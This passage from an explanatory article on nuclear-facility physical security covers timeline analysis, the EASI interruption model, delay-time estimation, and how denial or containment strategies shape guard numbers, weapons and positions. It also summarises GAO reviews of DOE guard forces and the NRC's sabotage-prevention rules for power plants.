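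A site can sensibly combine the two by positioning its guards to deny access and treating the time that attackers would still need inside as a reserve in case something goes wrong. This causes problems if the plan doesn't record which of the two the site has promised. Suppose attackers in an exercise enter the target area and guards defeat them ninety seconds later. One evaluator could record a success and another a failure, and both could cite the same strategy. A manager looking for savings could also move the guards further away, on the grounds that they would still arrive before the sabotage was finished. That would use up the reserve, even though the strategy would still be labeled "denial" in the plan.

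## How do analysts work out whether guards will arrive in time?

Analysts compare how long the attackers would still need with how long the guards would take to arrive. This is called a timeline analysis, and a manager can use it to test on paper whether guards could be stationed further from a vault. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) described physical security as "fundamentally a race". The paper came from Sandia National Laboratories, the DOE laboratory where much of this method originated. Analysts time the guards from the first alarm that somebody recognizes as an attack, and the race ends when the attackers achieve their goal.

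### Building the timeline

The analyst starts with a path, which is an ordered list of the tasks attackers must complete to get from outside the fence to their goal, such as crossing open ground or getting through a door. The analyst estimates the time and probability of detection for each task. The analyst also records whether the alarm would come at the beginning, middle or end of the task, since only the delay after an alarm helps the guards.

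A good sensor alone doesn't guarantee a high probability of detection. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) multiplies three probabilities: that the sensor picks something up, that the signal gets through, and that the person who evaluates it recognizes a real attack. If these are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90, the probability of detection is 0.84.

The response force time runs from the alarm until enough guards are in position to make the attackers stop and deal with them. It includes the time needed to assess the alarm, call the guards, collect weapons, travel and deploy. The course teaches analysts to use a time the guards can reliably meet. This will normally be longer than their average, because they would miss an average time in about half of responses.

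Rivera and colleagues pointed out that clever attackers would move quietly while an alarm could still bring the guards in time, and then hurry. The critical detection point is the last point at which an alarm could still bring the guards in time.

To find it, the analyst starts at the end of the attack and adds up the task times backwards until the total exceeds the response force time. The nearest sensor at or before that point is the critical one. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one sensor, up to and including the critical one, detects the attackers:

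probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)…(1 − Dₖ)

Here D₁ to Dₖ are the detection probabilities of the sensors that count. The formula assumes the sensors fail independently, so its result would be too optimistic if one power cut could disable two of them.

The course works through an attack on a pump. The attackers have five tasks, lasting 6, 84, 120, 84 and 20 seconds, with detection probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Each alarm comes at the end of its task, and the guards need 120 seconds to arrive. The attackers have 224 seconds of work left after the second task but only 104 after the third, so only the first two sensors can alert the guards in time. The probability that both miss the attackers is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the probability of interruption is 0.64, even though the last sensor is certain to detect them.

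The course then cuts the response to 40 seconds, adds 30 seconds of delay at the pump and puts a better sensor on the second task. Together these changes raise the probability to 0.9973, but the course remarks that a site probably wouldn't need them all. The third sensor misses the deadline by only 16 seconds, so the extra delay at the pump would be enough on its own to make that alarm early enough and raise the probability to 0.892. Cutting the response to 100 seconds would do the same, and so would moving the third alarm to the start of its task. Cutting the response from 100 seconds to 40 would add nothing by itself, because the fourth alarm would still leave the guards only 20 seconds.

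### One attack, three deadlines

The same method shows how much the guards' choice of strategy affects the time they have to respond. In a hypothetical attack, the intruders pass sensors at 0, 30, 90 and 270 seconds. Denial of access fails at 270 seconds, when they reach the material; denial of task fails at 390, when they finish their task there; and containment fails at 490, when they leave the site. The table shows how many seconds the guards have after each alarm.

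| Alarm at | Probability of detection | Time left for denial of access | Time left for denial of task | Time left for containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.8 | 270 s | 390 s | 490 s |
| 30 s | 0.5 | 240 s | 360 s | 460 s |
| 90 s | 0.9 | 180 s | 300 s | 400 s |
| 270 s | 0.9 | 0 s | 120 s | 220 s |

Suppose the guards need 200 seconds. For denial of access, only the first two alarms come early enough, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. For denial of task, the third alarm also counts, which raises the probability to 0.99. For containment, all four count, which raises it to 0.999. The critical detection point moves from the sensor at 30 seconds to the one at 90 and then to the one at 270, even though the building and the attackers are the same.

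If the guards need 320 seconds instead, the probabilities fall to 0 for denial of access, 0.90 for denial of task and 0.99 for containment. The site still has a 0.999 chance of detecting the attackers somewhere along the way, but that doesn't help a denial of access site, because even the first alarm leaves the guards only 270 seconds.

The strategy determines the deadline for the guards, and so how quickly they must respond. For a 0.99 probability of arriving in time, they must respond in under 180 seconds for denial of access, under 300 for denial of task and under 400 for containment. A site that uses denial of access cannot reach 0.999 however fast its guards respond, because the fourth alarm sounds just as the attackers reach the material. The site would need another sensor further out, or more delay after the last sensor.

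The figures for containment are higher because the analyst counts more outcomes as successes, not because the protection is better. The added outcomes include some in which the attackers have had the material for more than three minutes, which is acceptable only if they can't do their harm on the spot. Guards also get the extra time only if the attackers must carry something out, but thieves who copy data over a network might finish the task and get the data out at the same moment.

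Analysts may also need a different guard response time for each strategy, since the exits aren't in the same place as the vault. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, told analysts studying an intermediate point on a path to check how long the guards would take to reach that point. If guards can cover a site's gates in 100 seconds but need 200 to reach the vault, containment gives them a later deadline and a shorter journey than denial does.

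### Arriving is only half of it

Guards who arrive in time may still lose. The probability of neutralization is the chance that, once they have interrupted the attackers, the guards defeat them by killing, capturing or driving them off. System effectiveness is the product of the two:

system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

If guards have a 0.90 chance of interrupting an attack and a 0.80 chance of winning the fight that follows, the system has a 0.72 chance of stopping the attack. Raising the chance of interruption to 0.99 increases the overall chance only to 0.79, so better sensors soon stop helping much at a site with a weak guard force.

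Multiplying the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization is sound as long as both figures describe the same attack. Analysts have often worked them out separately, taking interruption from a timeline and neutralization from a simple model of each side's numbers, weapons and arrival times. The International Training Course taught this shortcut because it lacked time for a better method, but called it "now-discredited". One weakness is that a timeline treats the guards' arrival as a single event, when in practice some arrive before others and the attackers may fight them a few at a time. The course said that analysts in the United States instead turned the attackers' path into a detailed scenario and ran simulations or mock attacks, which can also account for the guards' numbers, weapons and positions.

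The course also mentions that a guard force could be so strong that analysts can treat the probability of neutralization as close to one. System effectiveness then equals the probability of interruption. But this holds only if the guards really are that strong, and the timeline provides no evidence of that.

### Allowing the times to vary

The calculation so far uses a single fixed time for each task, so a guard force that would arrive one second late counts as useless. Sandia's EASI model (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), from the 1970s, uses averages and standard deviations instead. It was simple enough for Bennett and Sasser to fit on a pocket calculator.

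EASI considers each sensor in turn and asks how likely it is to raise the first alarm, and how likely the guards are to win the race from there:

probability of interruption = A₁R₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂R₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃R₃ + …

Aᵢ is the probability that sensor i detects the attackers and that the message reaches the guards, so Aᵢ = Dᵢ × C, where C is the probability of successful communication. Rᵢ is the probability that the guards arrive in time after that alarm. EASI assumes that the time the attackers have left and the guards' response time are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), which gives:

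Rᵢ = Φ[(mᵢ − r) / √(sᵢ² + q²)]

Here mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and standard deviation of the attackers' remaining time, and r and q are the average and standard deviation of the guards' response time. Φ converts the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when the averages are equal, higher when the guards are faster on average, and lower when they are slower. To find sᵢ, the analyst adds the variances (the squared standard deviations) of the remaining tasks and takes the square root.

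In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, the attackers pass three sensors, with detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.97 and 0.97, and the guards take an average of four minutes to respond. The probability of interruption is only 0.35, because the second sensor's alarm leaves an average of 3.6 minutes and the guards rarely arrive in time. Improving the first sensor from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the probability of interruption to 0.75. Halving the response time raises it to 0.91, because the second sensor's alarm then comes early enough to be useful.

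EASI makes the most difference when the attackers' remaining time is close to the guards' response time. In the invented attack, the alarm at 90 seconds leaves 300 seconds for denial of task, and guards who need 320 are 20 seconds late on average, so the fixed-time method doesn't count that alarm. The training course's exercises set the standard deviation of every time at 30% of its average, which here is 90 seconds for the attackers and 96 for the guards. The combined standard deviation is √(90² + 96²), or about 132 seconds. The average shortfall is 0.15 of that, which gives the guards about a 0.44 chance of arriving in time.

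The next table applies EASI to the whole attack. It assumes perfect communication and gives each task its own 30% standard deviation.

| | Denial of access | Denial of task | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 s response, fixed times | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 200 s response, varying times | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 320 s response, fixed times | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 320 s response, varying times | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

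The largest fall, from 0.90 to 0.68, is for denial of task with the slower guards. Most of the original 0.90 came from the first sensor, which left the guards only 70 seconds to spare, and a slow response or fast attackers would often use that up. The hopeless case improves to 0.29, but the guards would be relying on luck. The comparison is a little unfair to the fixed-time method, because it treats 200 and 320 seconds as averages. An analyst who followed the course's advice would have entered longer, more reliable response times and got less optimistic answers.

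EASI also simplifies. Its normal distribution allows a task to take negative time, though with a 30% standard deviation this happens less than once in 2,000 tries. Its treatment of communication is a more practical problem. In the 1978 version, a message that fails after one alarm may still get through after a later one. Rivera and colleagues wrote the formula so that communication either works or fails for the whole attack, which suits a site where one broken radio system would stop every alarm from reaching the guards. With C at 0.95, the 0.68 in the table becomes 0.67 in the 1978 version and 0.65 in Rivera's.

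### Searching many paths

EASI and the pencil-and-paper method both examine one path at a time, and the analyst has to choose it. A high score on that path does not mean the site is safe, because the attackers may take another. The training course therefore rates a site by its worst path, assuming that attackers could find it.

Analysts list the possible routes by drawing an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the site as a series of areas around the target and every door, wall or gate between one area and the next. The sample facility in the course has six layers, with 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 ways through them, which makes 72 routes in. Thieves can leave by a different route, so there are 72 × 72 = 5,184 round trips, even before counting the attackers' choice of stealth, force or false papers at each layer. If the guards plan to stop thieves before they remove the material, analysts need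 to check only the 72 routes in. Containment is therefore harder to analyse, even though it gives the guards more time.

Software can search these routes for the one with the lowest probability of interruption. The search is a good way to find uneven protection, such as a strong vault door set in a weak wall. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), another set of training slides, includes "balanced delay" among its design principles. The principle follows from the same reasoning, since strengthening one route is of little use if another is easier.

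Rivera and colleagues thought ASSESS and ATLAS, the two Sandia programs they described, ranked paths of similar length reasonably well, but they advised analysts to treat the programs' probabilities with "significant skepticism". Both programs used a single fixed value for each time and probability. Replacing those values with distributions makes finding the attackers' best route harder. A program can build the fastest route from the fastest sections when times are fixed, but when times vary, the route with the best chance of beating a deadline may not be made of the best sections, because the sections' standard deviations don't simply add.

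A Monte Carlo simulation runs the attack many times, drawing the attackers' choices and times at random. It can handle almost any probability distribution, but it may never try the worst route. Analysts often use programs that use fixed values to find promising routes, then study those routes more closely with a simulation. Tsvetkov proposed a related method that compares simulated response times with a network of the intruders' tasks, of the kind used in project planning. Such a network can represent tasks that several people do at once, whereas EASI assumes a single group moving together.

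### Where the delay times come from

All these methods depend on estimates of how long each barrier would hold, and the evidence for those estimates is thin. Testing a barrier usually means destroying it, so budgets often limit a test to six repetitions or fewer, and many tests have three or fewer. Testers also get faster with practice, while real attackers may get only one attempt.

Analysts have usually dealt with this by assuming that the attackers are quick. One convention is to halve the average test time. Rivera and colleagues applied it to a path with seven barriers and 28 tasks, using real test data. The average times added up to 3,227 seconds (nearly 54 minutes), so the halved figure was 1,614 seconds (about 27 minutes). A site that planned for the lower figure would need its guards to arrive in roughly half the time.

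*Risk-Informed Access Delay Timeline Development*, by Osborn, Brooks and Thompson, describes a more pessimistic convention, in which analysts treat the fastest test time as the average and allow for times 50% shorter. The fastest time may already be exceptional, because the testers are usually experts with the tools and engineers sometimes show them a barrier's weakest parts before a second round of tests.

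Assuming a cautiously short time for every task makes the total extremely cautious, because the attackers would have to be unusually quick at all of them. Suppose each of the 28 tasks varied independently, with a standard deviation of 30%. The total would then have a standard deviation of about 400 seconds, and the attackers would finish in 1,614 seconds only about three times in 100,000, so the site would be paying to defend against a speed that attackers would almost never reach.

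However, that calculation depends on the tasks being independent, and they probably aren't. A well-trained team would be quick at most of them. If a team that was fast at one task was equally fast at the rest, the chance of finishing in 1,614 seconds would be about 5%, more than a thousand times higher. A site with Category I material could hardly ignore that risk. So the old conventions may be wasteful against an average team but reasonable against an expert one. Rivera and colleagues would have preferred separate models for experts, trained attackers and average people, but they had too little data to build them.

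The conventions also produce different results depending on how finely the analyst divides the work. A cautious estimate for getting through a wall may be much longer than the sum of cautious estimates for the six smaller steps that make up the same task, so the most detailed timelines can be the least realistic.

### Combining expert judgement with a few tests

Both Sandia teams proposed Bayesian methods, which start with an estimate based on earlier evidence or expert judgement and adjust it as test results come in. In an illustration from Rivera and colleagues, experts expect a task to take 30 units of time, with a standard deviation of 8. One test then gives 15, with a standard deviation of 10. The method weights each figure by one over its variance, so the less certain figure counts for less. The new estimate is 24.1. The experts' judgement has less influence as test results accumulate,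 and after ten tests averaging 15, the estimate falls to 16.1.

Rivera and colleagues gave each task a distribution of possible times and combined these into a distribution for the whole path. They used a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values. An analyst can then compare the attackers' total time with the guards' response time without treating either as known exactly.

Attackers may also fail altogether, for example if a tool breaks. Older timelines assumed that they would complete every task, and both teams suggested including the chance of failure. Osborn and colleagues asked experts for the lowest, most likely and highest probability of success at each task, and fitted a curve called a beta distribution to the answers. The curve has two parameters, a and b, which behave roughly like counts of past successes and failures. After k successes in n tests, they become a + k and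 b + n − k. For example, if a and b start at 2 and 1, the expected chance of success is 2/3. After three successes in four tests, they become 5 and 2, and the expected chance rises to 5/7, or about 0.71.

This method's results also depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. Extra steps made attackers look too fast under the old conventions, but here they make attackers look too likely to fail, which is the more dangerous mistake for a site. Osborn and colleagues imagined two experts estimating the attackers' chance of success at each of 60 tasks, one at 0.99 and the other at 0.95. The attackers' chance of completing all 60 is 0.55 by the first estimate and 0.05 by the second. With only five tasks, the results would be 0.95 and 0.77. Osborn and colleagues advised against splitting tasks unnecessarily, and suggested keeping cautious estimates for some tasks and using the new method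 only where it made sense. Their method also doesn't explicitly model links between tasks, so it leaves the problem of the uniformly skilled team largely unsolved.

### Moving the critical detection point

The critical detection point shifts when times vary. If the guards are slow on a particular day, the last useful alarm is farther from the target. EASI doesn't need to identify the point because it adds up the contributions of all the sensors. However, analysts who use it often report a single probability for one path without saying how uncertain it is.

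*A Probabilistic Expression for Physical Protection Performance* (2014), from Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA, summarized one attempt to fix this. Terao and Suzuki replaced EASI's probabilities of detection, communication and timely arrival with distributions, then ran 5,000 trials of an attack on a hypothetical facility to get a range of values for the probability of interruption.

In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath added multiple paths and a critical detection point that could move between runs. They simulated attacks on a hypothetical research institute 100,000 times for each combination of attacker strategy and insider help. The simulated guards took an average of 700 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 30%. Depending on their strategy, the attackers chose their route at random, rushed, tried to avoid detection,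 combined speed with stealth, or knew the site well enough to take its weakest path.

With no insider, the average probability of interruption was 0.86 against attackers who chose their path at random and 0.83 against those who took the weakest path. Complete knowledge of the site thus lowered the probability by only 0.03, perhaps because the hypothetical site's routes were fairly evenly protected. Insiders made more difference. Against the weakest-path attackers, the probability fell to 0.81 when an insider disabled detection at one element of the site, 0.77 when the insider removed delay there, and 0.73 when the insider did both. The results hardly changed when the simulation drew detection probabilities from a different type of distribution, so analysts can probably worry less about that choice than about the delay times.

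In the same simulation, one sensor configuration costing about $19,000 gave a probability of interruption of 0.98, while configurations costing about $28,000 gave probabilities from 0.6 to 0.98. The prices are rough, because Ozkutuk and Chirayath multiplied ordinary supplier prices by five to allow for nuclear-grade equipment. Still, the result fits the timeline, in which even an excellent sensor doesn't help guards arrive in time if it comes after the critical detection point.

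*Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2026) compared moving critical detection points with fixed ones. The moving points produced a wider spread of results, so an analyst who fixes the point in advance may be too confident in the result. Ozkutuk's thesis, *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (2023), recommended judging a site by the lower end of the spread instead of the average. For the weakest path without an insider, the average was 0.83 and the standard deviation was 0.06, which puts two standard deviations below the average at 0.71. A site that required 0.80 would pass if judged by the average but fail if judged by the lower figure.

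Some analysts use ratings instead of precise numbers. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module on a tabletop method, warns that calculated results can "falsely imply greater accuracy" than the data support. In the method's simpler version, experts rate detection, assessment, engagement (arriving in time) and neutralization at each step of an attack, from very low to very high. A step's overall rating is the lowest of these four, since all four must work. The whole scenario gets the rating of its highest-rated step, since the guards need to stop the attackers only once.

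This is quick and helps experts see which part of a system is weak, but the ratings can mislead. "High" covers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8. If all four parts of a step are high, at 0.7 each, the step also counts as high, yet the chance that all four work is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, which is "low" on the module's scale. Counting only the best step can also understate the guards' chance of success, because it ignores the chance that they succeed at another step.

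## How does the choice of strategy change guard numbers, weapons and positions?

Planners use the timeline to set a deadline for the guards, then decide where they wait, how many are on duty and what weapons they carry. At a denial site the fight has to happen before attackers reach the material, so guards must already be at or near it when the attack begins. At a containment site attackers may reach the material first, so guards have time to come from gates, patrols and other routine posts.

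In its 2012 planning standard, DOE considered it unlikely that guards at a containment site would routinely occupy positions around the target, so the plan has to allow time for them to get there after an alarm. They should still take up positions that planners chose in advance, with a clear view of the target area.

Containment also limited where guards could be stationed. DOE's *Protective Force* (2005), a manual since replaced, told every site to keep its guards at target areas or in suitable "ready positions" to the extent possible, whether their job was to deny, contain or interrupt.

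### Prepared and hasty defence

DOE's standard describes two postures. In a prepared defence, guards are already in well-designed fighting positions when attackers enter the area the guards plan to cover with fire. In a hasty defence, guards reach partly protected positions just before the attackers enter that area.

A prepared defence needs fewer guards than an improvised one to defeat the same attack. Its guards have solid cover, they know the distances to landmarks in front of them, and barriers have steered the attackers towards ground that several positions can fire on at once. Guards who have just run to a half-protected corner have fewer of these advantages, and may still be working out who is covering which direction.

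Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site needs one guard for every two attackers in a prepared defence and one for every attacker in a hasty one. Against twelve attackers, it needs six guards for a prepared defence and twelve for a hasty one. If the design basis threat rises to sixteen attackers, the prepared defence needs two more guards and the hasty one needs four more. DOE wanted a defence that depended as little as possible on attackers' numbers and tactics, which is useful when headquarters keeps revising the threat.

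The evidence for the claim comes from military planning. DOE says its estimates are consistent with "broad planning factors" in a US Marine Corps guide to comparing opposing forces. Those factors are meant for military units, which are usually much larger than a shift of guards, so they are better evidence that preparation helps than of how much it helps.

Whether guards reach their positions in time depends on how early the alarm comes as well as how far they have to go. If guards need 90 seconds to reach their positions and attackers come into range 60 seconds after the first alarm, the guards are still in the open when the shooting starts. If a sensor further out raised the alarm 90 seconds earlier, the same guards would be in position with a minute to spare. DOE therefore lets a site staff its hardened posts near the target either all the time or only after an alarm, as long as the site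 can detect attackers at the empty posts or keep them out. Where detection is weaker, DOE advises sites to slow attackers down, respond faster or both.

### Fewer defenders, but a bigger payroll

A prepared defence needs fewer guards in the fight, but guards in fighting positions can't do much else, and someone has to staff those positions on every shift. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave, sickness and training take up 15% of their paid time, the post needs 4.9 people. The six guards in the invented example would require about 30 people on the payroll.

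The containment site needs twelve guards if they arrive in a hurry, but it may be able to draw all twelve from gates and patrols that it staffs anyway. Containment could then add almost nothing to the payroll, provided those guards are near enough and can leave their posts during an attack. Denial can therefore cost more even when it needs half as many defenders.

Sites can cut the cost by giving unarmed work to unarmed staff. In its 2005 manual, DOE told sites to do this for escort duty, access control and alarm monitoring where practicable. DOE's *Protection Program Operations* (2016) required sites with Category I or II material to use technology and other alternatives to manpower, so that guards could concentrate on protecting the material. This suits a denial site, which can move the freed officers closer to the vault. At a containment site, cutting the armed jobs could leave too few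 officers to carry out the plan, because an officer at a gate may also be one of the twelve it relies on.

Guards get tired when too few people staff too many posts. The 2005 manual advised sites to schedule guards for no more than 12 hours a day and 60 hours a week. It also required sites with Category I or II material to set up training shifts so that officers could practise as a unit, which further raises the number of people needed per post. DOE's 2012 standard sets no single minimum force for its sites, unlike the NRC's rules for power reactors, which require at least ten armed responders.

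The 2005 manual also divided armed officers into three levels that roughly matched the strategies. Level I officers fought from fixed positions and were not expected to move more than about 50 yards from them. Level II officers were mobile, and their main job was to deny attackers access to the target. Level III officers specialized in recapture, recovery and pursuit. Level I officers had to run half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds, while the other two levels had to run a mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds.

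In September 2008, according to GAO, six DOE sites with long-term Category I missions had 2,339 unionized officers and 376 supervisors. Of the officers, 802 were at level I, 906 at level II and 447 at level III, with the rest in unarmed or other positions. The level III officers, about a fifth of the total, specialized in responding after the first line of defence had failed, even though most DOE sites were supposed to practise denial.

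GAO also described stricter denial rules in 2010 than in 2004. In 2010, it said sites had to keep attackers from getting hold of a nuclear weapon or test device, and from having enough time to do harm with other Category I material. In 2004, it said denial of task was enough for weapons, and some sites could rely on containment for material. GAO doesn't explain the difference, although DOE's April 2004 decisions about which sites had an improvised device concern may account for part of it. A site that had to switch needed more guards near the vault on every shift.

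### Weapons that stay put and weapons that move

Heavy weapons are more useful to the side that doesn't have to carry them. DOE considers crew-served weapons, which are operated by a small team and include machine guns, most effective in fixed, hardened posts with a good view, and it recommends placing such posts close to the target. A guard running from a gate can't easily bring a machine gun. A site can store weapons and ammunition at the positions in advance, as DOE suggests, but it then has to protect them.

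Armoured vehicles suit either strategy because they can drive out to engage attackers or park in a prepared position and serve as a fixed post. At a containment site, they are mainly useful for bringing a protected weapon to whichever side of the building the attackers try to leave by. DOE advises a crew of at least two, one of them in command, so each vehicle also increases the number of officers needed on a shift.

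An officer can fire a remotely operated weapon from a protected room some distance away. The position is ready at all times, and the officer is much harder to hit. DOE suggested reserving these weapons for officers who train to less demanding standards, which would free the fittest officers for work on foot. The weapons depend on cameras, power and data links, and if a single fault disabled several of them, the site would lose several defenders at once. They also raise questions about when an operator may shoot, and by March 2006 DOE's manual included guidelines on their use.

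Fighting around a workplace is difficult with any weapon. An attack may come when the building is full of staff, and DOE warns that staff may block the guards' view, movement or fire. Denial reduces this problem if the guards can stop attackers well outside the building. Containment can make it worse, because the attackers may be inside with the staff when the guards arrive.

### When to commit the reserve

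A site that uses a denial strategy has to pay for two forces, because DOE's standard counts the special response team separately from the guards trying to prevent access.

Sites have not always kept a separate team. An older DOE order required a special response capability at all times but let a site provide it with a full-time team, a team formed during the emergency, or outside police. Forming a team during the emergency is cheap, but it takes officers away from the defence just as the attack begins. Outside police may still be travelling when the site needs them. The NRC required companies holding "formula quantities" of strategic material, roughly its equivalent of Category I, to have tactical response teams.

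Even with a full-time team, the commander has to weigh saving the denial fight against keeping enough strength for a recapture. Suppose the guards in front have a 0.80 chance of stopping the attack alone and a 0.90 chance with the reserve. If attackers get through, a fresh reserve has a 0.60 chance of recapturing the material, while one that has already fought has only 0.10. The chance of ending up with the material secure is:

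holding the reserve back = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92

sending it in early = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.91

These figures are almost the same. But the calculation counts a recapture as equal to a successful denial, which is reasonable only if the attackers want to steal the material. If they can do harm on the spot, many recaptures will come too late. If only one in three came in time, the figures would be 0.84 for holding the reserve back and 0.90 for sending it in. The better decision therefore depends on what intruders could do with the material, which the commander needs to know before the attack.

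A commander in a gunfight won't have precise probabilities, and may not know whether all the attackers have appeared yet. Planners can make the choice easier by having the site call for outside help at the first confirmed alarm, so that a second team is already on its way if the first has to fight.

Containment leaves more work for the reserve. Once attackers hold a building, they have the cover and the guards must come to them, so the attackers gain the advantage of a prepared defence. With the invented ratio from earlier, dislodging twelve attackers could require 24 guards. Some of the money a site saves by not posting guards around the vault may therefore have to go into a larger assault force, or into a firm agreement with somebody who has one. Any comparison with denial should include the cost of recapture.

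### GAO's findings in 2005

GAO's two reviews of DOE's guards give some evidence of how hard these requirements are to meet. In 2005 GAO examined five sites outside NNSA that had Category I material. The sites had 1,040 officers at levels II and III, and GAO interviewed 105 officers chosen at random. The sample was too small to represent all the officers, but their managers did not choose who took part.

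Most of the 105 guards felt ready for the job as they knew it. All but three said that they and their colleagues understood what to do in an attack, and 65 rated their force's readiness as high, while 16 rated it low. According to training records, 103 met the fitness standard, but only 79 had requalified with their main rifle within the required six months. But 74 guards were not at all confident that they could defeat the larger attack described in DOE's October 2004 threat policy.

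Several of the shortfalls affected the guards' ability to move and coordinate:

- 66 officers, spread across all five sites, did not always have dependable radios.
- 42 said they had very limited opportunities for tactical training, including 16 members of special response teams.
- Only one of the five sites had armoured vehicles, although every NNSA site with Category I material had them. DOE did not require them.
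- One site had no special response team of its own. It relied on another organization under an agreement that nobody had fully tested.
- At two sites, 14 of the 30 officers interviewed described their patrol vehicles as old, in poor condition and unsuitable for pursuit and recovery.

Guards converging on a building from several directions or chasing a vehicle off the site need working radios, while guards in prepared positions could perhaps manage for a while with bad ones. Two of the five sites belonged to the Office of Environmental Management, which had until recently relied mostly on containment. Some of the weakest equipment was therefore the kind that containment and its fallbacks depend on most.

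### The Tactical Response Force

DOE had already concluded that its guards needed to change. A classified review in June 2004 found that they had historically focused more on industrial security and keeping order than on preparing for battle. The Secretary of Energy proposed an "elite force" modelled on the US military's Special Forces. From 2005 the proposal became the Tactical Response Force, a programme to train officers to "move, shoot, and communicate" as units, with stricter fitness and firearms standards for many of them.

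Officials told GAO in 2005 that the change would take about five years. When GAO reported again in January 2010, one of the three sites it had visited had put most of the main elements in place, but NNSA did not expect its sites to finish until the end of fiscal year 2011. NNSA's sites first received dedicated training money for the programme in fiscal year 2009. Three of the six sites still used an older job classification that let officers fill level II positions while meeting only the lower fitness standard.

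Spending on guards and physical security across DOE rose by almost 60% after inflation between 2001 and 2008, to $862 million. Some sites bought advanced weapons before they had properly trained officers to use them or included them in response plans. In 2007 DOE's inspector general found that one site had not adequately trained officers to use a weapon central to its strategy, and a follow-up inspection in 2008 found similar problems at several other sites. A plan based on such a weapon being fully effective may station too few guards around it.

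The stricter standards also threatened older officers' jobs. An officer who could no longer run the mile was supposed to move to a fixed post or an unarmed job, but the six sites had only 110 unarmed positions, less than 5% of the force. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where DOE assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, managers at first classified every guard position as requiring the higher standard. This contributed to a 44-day strike in 2007, and the settlement let some officers meet the lower standard.

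The settlement also made tactical sense, because a prepared defence can use many experienced officers who shoot well but no longer run fast. By 2012 DOE was recommending a force made up mostly of people in well-prepared positions, with a relatively small number of specially trained officers to manoeuvre against attackers. It also advised planners to rely as little as possible on complex or aggressive manoeuvres. Recapture and pursuit still require officers who can run fast, so a site that relies on containment has fewer places for those who fall below the higher standard.

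### What has changed since

The shortfalls GAO found are between sixteen and twenty-one years old and are poor evidence of how ready DOE's guards are today. The 2008 threat policy assumed a generally smaller and less capable attacking force than the 2005 version, so sites no longer had to plan for the attack that worried the officers in 2005. Two of the five sites also merged in 2005, and by 2010 only the merged site and one of the other three were among the six that DOE expected to keep Category I material for the foreseeable future.

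DOE's *Implementation Plan Report to Congress* (2011) followed up GAO's recommendation that the department help guards stay in their jobs longer and retire on better terms. In 2010, DOE was also trying out a more tactical training course, but new officers still took the old basic one. Hojnacke (2023), in *Security Policy Updates*, listed a Tactical Response Force course as the replacement for that basic training, so new officers were by then starting with the military-style approach.

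However, the 2012 standard was a guide to applying DOE's official tactical doctrine, which is no longer in force. The doctrine was an attachment to another order, and DOE cancelled the attachment in August 2021 when it issued a new order on guard forces (Hojnacke, 2021, *Protective Force Operations*). The military reasoning about cover, warning and reserves hasn't changed, but under Order 470.7, DOE's current security order, a site's guard numbers and positions depend mainly on its approved plan.

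The table compares what each strategy usually requires. DOE says little about positions specifically for denial of task, so that row is partly inference.

| Strategy | Response time | Guard placement | Weapons and equipment | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of access | Guards must be in position before attackers reach the material | Prepared positions at or near the target, with some staffed on every shift | Machine guns in hardened posts, remotely operated weapons, armoured vehicles in prepared positions | Usually too late for the main fight, but useful as a second reserve |
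| Denial of task | Guards must stop attackers before they finish, so some travel is possible if the task is long | Near the target, with a team ready to go inside | Much the same, plus equipment for entering the building | Useful only if the task takes longer than the drive |
| Containment | Guards must cover the exits before attackers leave with the material | Routine posts and patrols, then positions around the target after an alarm | Weapons that guards can carry or store near the exits, vehicles that can reposition, dependable radios | Can cover roads and supply or reinforce the assault team |
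| Off-site recovery | No fixed deadline, but the search gets harder with every minute | Whichever guards are still able to pursue | Fast, reliable vehicles and radios that work beyond the site | Essential from the start |

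## Why must attackers at a nuclear power plant be stopped before they finish?

Guards at a nuclear power plant are mainly there to stop sabotage. Used reactor fuel would be hard to turn into a weapon, and DOE puts highly irradiated material in its lowest category for theft. The fuel is intensely radioactive, though, and it keeps producing heat after operators shut the reactor down, so pumps must keep supplying water to cool it. If saboteurs disable enough of that equipment, the fuel can overheat and melt even if guards capture them all a minute later.

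The NRC therefore expects guards to stop saboteurs before they finish. Its rule for power plants, section 73.55 of the federal nuclear regulations (*Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*), requires each company to design its protection "to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage". At all times, the company must be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize attackers as strong as the NRC's design basis threat. Interdiction is the NRC's word for what DOE calls interruption.

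The NRC's notice about its guidance, *Target set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants*, gives widespread melting of the fuel and destruction of the core as examples of core damage. Plants keep spent fuel under water in pools, and the concern there is that a pool loses its water and exposes the fuel.

The rule grew out of orders that the NRC issued after the attacks of September 2001. According to the Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), plants responded to those orders with more patrols, guard posts and barriers, larger security forces, and vehicle checks further from the reactor. Companies had to comply with the rule by 31 March 2010.

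### Target sets

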